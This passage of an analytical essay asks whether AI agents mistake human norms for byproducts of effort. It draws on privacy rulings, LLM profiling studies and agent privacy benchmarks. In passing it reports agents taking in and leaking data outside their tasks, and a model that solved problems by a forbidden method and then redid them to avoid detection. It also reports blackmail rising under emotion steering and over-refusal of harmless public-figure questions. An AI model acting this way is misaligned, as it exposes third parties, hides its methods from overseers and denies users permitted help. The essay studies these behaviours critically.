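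American judges have argued about a similar question for decades. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists wanted any rap sheet, or summary of arrests and convictions, that the FBI had on a man whose company had defence contracts. They argued that he had almost no privacy to protect because the events in a rap sheet had already been public. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The government said that "practical obscurity" protected the scattered records.

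Those records were scattered because each court and police force kept its own files, not because anyone meant to protect Medico. The obscurity was a byproduct, and the Court protected it anyway. But the Court also cited deliberate limits on disclosure. Congress had restricted who could receive rap sheets, and 47 states did not release the parts of a criminal history that had not led to a conviction. Officials' restraint was therefore at least partly deliberate, but the ruling does not explain why ordinary people held back.

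Justice Alito gave both explanations in one sentence of his concurring opinion in *US v. Jones* (2012), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. Alito wrote that people had expected that the police "would not", and for the most part "simply could not", secretly record every movement of a car for so long. Without GPS, this would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. He left open whether long tracking might be acceptable for extraordinary crimes, since the police might have paid for it even before GPS. That exception makes more sense if the old protection came from cost rather than from a norm.

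Alito also warned that technology can change what people expect, and that they may come to accept a loss of privacy as inevitable. So if agents profiled everyone and developers then asked people what they expected, the profiling might have changed the answer.

The Court has since gone further than Alito did. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had obtained data from Google about phones near a credit union, and the majority held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The vote was 6–3, and the ruling does not ban police from getting such data, according to Macdonald (2026) in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*. According to the official summary, location histories let police reconstruct people's past movements "with no real effort". The Court also rejected the government's argument that a short period of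 data should not count as a search, although Alito had thought that short tracking on public streets was compatible with people's expectations of privacy. Officers could always have followed a known suspect for two hours, so the new rule does more than restore the practical difficulty that used to limit tracking.

Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) gives a general account of such cases. A "latent structural constraint" is a difficulty that comes from the state of technology and stops people from doing something on a large scale. Unlike a fence, it wasn't designed to do this. One of Surden's examples is financial information in court files. Anyone looking for it once had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files, and read through thousands of pages. That effort protected people's privacy until courts put searchable files online.

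Lawmakers have little reason to forbid something that is impractical for almost everyone, so Surden warns against treating the absence of a law as a decision to leave people unprotected. A model trained only on text could make a similar mistake. When compiling everything about a neighbour would take weeks, few people bother to write that one shouldn't do it, so a norm that most people would endorse if asked may rarely appear in the training text.

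Surden suggests asking what a new technology makes easier, which unwanted behaviour the earlier difficulty was preventing, and what else could prevent it. AI agents make searching, reading and matching easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how easy these tasks now are. They found 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed everything that directly identified them, and had an agent with web search work out who they were. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, for between $1 and $4 each. These users had not been hiding, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who were. The researchers note that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but might need hours, so the change is mostly in how much work identification takes.

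In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report building an agent that starts with little more than a name and an employer and compiles a profile with over 90% factual accuracy in ten minutes, for less than $3. At that price, profiling every adult in a city with 100,000 adults would cost under $300,000. Such an agent can also combine sources to infer facts that no single source contains. In one example, someone posts the acceptance email for a first conference paper, with the personal details masked, and separately mentions good food near campus. The platform shows the person's city, the city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers. Together, these details reveal the person's name.

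Chen and colleagues also analysed a social media case in which AI search tools had put together information about students. Most of the relevant comments, out of 2,159 in total, expressed concern, even though facts such as a student's school were often public already. The researchers chose this case because it had caused a strong reaction, so the comments are not a fair sample of public opinion. The outcry also doesn't prove that a norm was what kept people from putting such information together before. But people's objections matter more than that history for deciding what an agent should do now.

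### What agents do with other people's information

Tests suggest that agents do not reliably learn restraint. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) measured how often ten agents took in data outside the scope of their tasks. All ten did, at rates from 7% for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Agents that completed more tasks tended to take in more out-of-scope data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This could be because agents treat human restraint as a byproduct of effort, or because better agents simply open more files while looking for what they need.

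Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying how much effort it takes to open a file. They would also give agents an index of what each file contains, so that agents don't have to open a file to find out. Suppose a colleague's medical file would slightly improve an answer. An agent that had learned a norm would leave the file alone however little effort it took to open, while an agent that had learned a byproduct would open it once the effort was small enough.

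*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether fifteen computer-use agents disclosed information where it did not belong. Among agents that completed more than 75% of their tasks, the leakage rate excluding refusals ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Disclosing information is different from collecting it, but the gap is still hard to explain if agents get their sense of privacy mainly from human text, because their developers presumably trained them on much of the same text. Differences in post-training seem a more likely reason.

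Agents can also hold back too much. In the experiments for *ToolSmith* (2026), GPT-5 refused to answer questions such as who was in a photograph, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure, so it scored below open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on some benchmarks. Refusals can also harm users, such as a tenant who wants to know whether a landlord has a history of fraud. Surden points out that the old practical barriers prevented harmless and useful searches as well as unwanted ones, and recommends preventing only what is known to be undesirable.

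An agent can often compromise by looking up only what the user's purpose requires. Someone hiring a plumber needs to see her licence and reviews, but not her divorce papers. Most people would probably accept this compromise whether the old restraint was a convention or a byproduct.

The agent can't take the middle course when the profile is itself the purpose, as when a user asks for everything about a former girlfriend. If an unwanted profile does 100 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request, the agent should refuse whenever the chance that she would object is above about 1%. The agent can therefore have good reason to refuse even if it is nearly certain that people once held back from compiling such profiles only because of the work involved.

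### Whether models inherit norms from text

Some people expect models to pick up human norms without much special effort. The Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?* bases this expectation on how people use language. A promise binds the person who makes it, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse admits a standard while explaining why someone fell short of it. To predict such exchanges well, a model has to learn the standards behind them. On this view, post-training mainly selects among behaviours the model has already learned. According to the essay, not everything models learn this way is good, since they "inherit all of us", including the ways people bluff and cut corners.

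As evidence, the essay cites a comparison of models with and without post-training on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players can remember and retaliate, the models without post-training predicted people better by nearly ten to one. In single-round games, the post-trained models predicted better. The essay suggests that pretraining preserves a wide range of human strategies and post-training narrows that range.

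The argument works best for norms that people invoke in writing, and excuses can be especially informative. Somebody who writes "I have to confess that I looked you up" is excusing the search, which is evidence of a norm against it. Somebody who writes "Sorry, I didn't have time to look you up" is excusing the failure to search, which is evidence that not searching is a byproduct of limited time. Both sentences sound natural, so the evidence about a quick search before a meeting may be mixed. People will have written fewer excuses of either kind about complete profiles of strangers, because so few people could make one. Plenty of writing condemns stalkers and secret police, but a model could conclude from it that their motives are wrong and the profiles are not.

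The essay also predicts that alignment will deepen as models get larger and learn more about human norms. In *PrivacyPeek*, larger agents tended to show less restraint, but this is weak evidence against the essay because the agents came from different developers and differed in many ways besides size.

The essay takes models' faults as a sign that they have absorbed human norms, because people also have the faults it lists, such as sycophancy and overclaiming. But an agent can profile strangers without showing any of these faults. An agent that compiles a long file on every job applicant may be doing what a conscientious assistant would do with unlimited time.

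One objection discussed in the essay is that a model could represent norms without being bound by them, as an actor can play a saint without being one. The essay's reply is that such a model has still learned the structure that makes post-training work. That seems fair, but developers still have to select restraint, and the range from 14% to 98% suggests that some have done this far better than others.

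Whether a model keeps agreements could also depend on the attribution. People keep agreements partly because the other side can punish them, and that reason may not apply to an agent that has many copies and no reputation to lose. If the agent attributes human cooperation to fear of retaliation, it may break agreements whenever it can do so safely. According to the essay, people play closer to the predictions of game theory in single-round games, so some of their cooperation probably depends on what happens later. But people have also written a great deal about why one should keep a promise that nobody can enforce, and a model can learn from that too.

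Cutting corners is different because nobody wants the agent to keep the human habit. The essay describes how Anthropic's Mythos model occasionally reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. It compares this to the behaviour of employees with too much work and too little supervision. If people cut corners because of pressure, an agent with ample time should have no reason to, but a model may respond to pressure as people do even when the pressure isn't real. The essay cites Anthropic's work on patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model blackmail more often in a test, and Anthropic traces these patterns largely to pretraining. Truthfully telling an agent that it has plenty of time might therefore reduce corner-cutting, though this is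 a guess.

### Waiting for approval

At the ticket company, an engineer who wants to delete old mail accounts has to file a request, and a manager typically approves it after five days. The manager may be busy, or the team may have an understanding that requests stay open for five days so that anyone who still needs an account can say so. In that case, the length of the wait would be a convention, because six days would work as well as five. An archive that records only when each request was filed and approved fits both explanations.

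Now suppose one agent files the requests and another approves them. If they think the delay is a byproduct, they will finish in seconds, and someone may lose an account before hearing about the plan. If they think it is a norm, they will wait five days to delete an empty test account.

How long they should wait depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a request is wrong and *H* the harm it would then do. Let *c* be the cost of each hour of delay, and suppose that people notice wrong requests at a steady rate of λ per hour. The expected cost of waiting *t* hours is

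*ct* + *pH* e^(−λ*t*),

which is smallest at

*t** = ln(λ*pH*/*c*)/λ.

If λ*pH* is less than *c*, it is best not to wait at all.

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance of doing $100,000 of harm, delay costs $10 an hour, and λ is 0.1, meaning people take ten hours on average to notice a mistake. The best wait is about 23 hours, with an expected cost of $330. Approving immediately costs $1,000 and waiting five days costs $1,200, so both simple attributions lead to bad policies in this case. If the possible harm were only $1,000, the agents should approve immediately.

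These numbers are invented, and the argument does not rest on any test of how agents handle approvals, but it does suggest what to look for. Faster agents save the time a manager would have taken to get to the request. However, λ depends on the people who might object, and they are no faster than before. The old delay included both the manager's time and the time others had to object, and an agent has to separate the two before it can safely shorten the delay.

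Having a second person review a request may also have started as a byproduct. People divide up work because nobody has time to do everything, so the person who approves a request often knows things that the person who filed it did not. Two copies of the same model differ much less, so they may miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do. The agents that quickly confirmed one another's wrong time estimates suggest that this is a realistic concern.

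The agents can often act sensibly without knowing why approval used to take five days. They could announce the deletion and disable the accounts immediately, then wait five days to erase the data. The attribution matters most when a step is irreversible and delaying it would cause serious problems.

### Saying "I think"

People write "I think" when they are unsure, and also when they are sure but want to be polite. The hedge is a byproduct of limited knowledge in the first case and a convention in the second. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a model knows more than the people who wrote its training text, as an agent might after reading all of a server's logs. The agent should say "The disk is full" if people hedged because they were unsure, but "I think the disk is full" if they hedged to be polite.

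Polite hedges make hedges that express real doubt less useful. Suppose an agent is sure of half its answers and gets 99% of those right, but only 60% of the rest. Suppose also that, on a common scale, the effort of checking any answer is 1 and the harm from relying on a wrong one is 10.

| When the agent hedges | What the reader does | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only when unsure | Checks the hedged answers | 0.55 |
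| Always | Checks everything | 1.00 |
| Never | Trusts everything | 2.05 |

Dropping the hedges altogether is the worst policy in this example. An agent could adopt it even after correctly attributing the hedges to gaps in people's knowledge, if it wrongly concludes that it has no such gaps. Identifying the cause correctly helps only if the agent also judges its own knowledge well.

The ambiguity also affects how an agent interprets other people. If a manager writes "I don't think we should delete those accounts", she may be guessing or politely giving an order. An agent that takes every hedge as a sign of ignorance might decide it knows better and delete the accounts. Asking her takes little time and is acceptable in either case.

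Hedging probably depends less on the attribution than restraint does. Human text contains useful variation, because the same person may write about a subject before and after learning it, or explain it to both a friend and a superior. Developers can also check which of a model's answers were right and reward it for hedging the others, without knowing why people hedge. This conclusion rests on argument rather than on measurements of how models express uncertainty.

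### What people do not mention

Researchers use the term reporting bias for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. A fact may go unmentioned because it is too obvious or trivial to be worth the words, because the writer doesn't know it, or because it would be improper to mention. A simple model multiplies three probabilities:

p(mention) = *k* × *w* × *a*.

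Here *k* is the probability that the writer knows the fact, *w* is the probability that a writer who knows it thinks it is worth mentioning, and *a* is the probability that a writer who would otherwise mention it considers it acceptable to do so. The frequency with which people mention the fact in text gives only the product of these probabilities, not each one separately.

Suppose managers at the ticket company write yearly reviews of their staff. When an employee's health has affected his work, the review mentions his health 2% of the time. That rate could result from any one of the three factors being 0.02 while the other two are 1. The company then gives the job to an agent that can read the sick-leave records, which raises *k* to 1. If the agent can also write as much as it likes, *w* may rise to 1 as well.

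| Why managers rarely mention health | Managers | Agent with the records | Agent with the records and unlimited room |
|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't worth the words | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| They don't know about it | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| It would be improper | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Only the last row describes a convention. If that explanation is right but the agent acts on a different one, it will reveal employees' illnesses to everyone who reads the reviews, and it cannot undo this. If the agent makes the opposite mistake, an employee may get a poor rating that his manager would have changed had she known he was ill. The agent could avoid both mistakes by asking the employee whether he wants the review to mention his illness.

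A model may be able to distinguish the causes using evidence from other kinds of writing. Obvious facts appear in children's books and guides for foreigners, previously unknown facts appear after their discovery, and improper facts appear in complaints about the people who mentioned them. This evidence is scarcest for subjects that nearly everybody avoids. This account, like the numbers in the table, rests on argument, and an experiment would have to show whether models use the evidence.

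### Comparing the behaviours

| Human pattern | Limit an agent may lack | Agent's act if a convention | Agent's act if a byproduct | Cost of wrongly assuming a convention | Cost of wrongly assuming a byproduct | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not profiling strangers | Labour of searching | Wants a reason first | Profiles anyone on request | Refuses useful searches | Exposes people to strangers | Evidence on costs and agents' behaviour, argument on the cause |
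| Slow approval | Busy people | Waits as long as people did | Approves at once | Wastes days | Leaves no time to object | Argument |
| "I think" | Lack of knowledge | Hedges even when sure | Hedges only when unsure | Makes readers check everything | Sounds blunt, or ignores polite orders | Argument |
| Not mentioning health in reviews | Lack of knowledge or room | Leaves it out | Puts it in | Hides a fair excuse | Reveals private facts | Argument |
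| Keeping agreements | Risk of retaliation | Keeps them | Breaks them when safe | Gives up some gains | Loses others' trust | Some evidence on people, argument on agents |
| Cutting corners | Shortage of time | Does so anyway | Stops | Does poor work | Differs from colleagues | Some evidence on models, argument on the cause |

Restraint towards strangers comes closest to meeting every condition for the ambiguity to matter. Profiling has already become easier, and human text contains little about a practice that was rarely possible. The person harmed is also absent from the conversation. A user who asks for a profile and gets a good one will be satisfied, and the stranger may never find out about it. If developers train agents on users' ratings, training will reward such profiles. By contrast, the reader of an overconfident answer may discover the error and complain.

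### Behaviours that do not depend on the attribution

Some norms should survive the removal of a human limit because people have argued for them on other grounds. Honesty, for example, may be partly a byproduct of the effort and memory it takes to keep a lie consistent, which would be easier for an agent with a perfect record of everything it has said. But people who write against lying mostly say that it wrongs the person who believes the lie or that it destroys trust, and neither reason depends on how hard lying is. For a model that has learned these reasons, it doesn't matter whether people are honest partly to avoid that effort. The essay's argument about inherited norms is much more convincing for honesty than for restraint.

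Because of the privacy rulings, some forms of restraint are gradually moving into this group. Judges have now explained in writing why it matters that nobody can cheaply reconstruct a person's movements, and future models can be trained on those explanations. But the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a model would still have to extend the judges' reasons to a private user who wants to know where his neighbour goes.

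Explicit instructions also remove the dependence, but only for what they cover. If the company tells its agent to leave health out of reviews, the agent may still have to guess whether to mention an employee's divorce.

In other cases, the same action is acceptable under both explanations. People seldom send work emails at three in the morning, perhaps because they are asleep, or perhaps because they think it rude to wake a colleague. Unless the message is urgent, an agent can write the email at three and schedule it for nine without knowing which explanation is correct.
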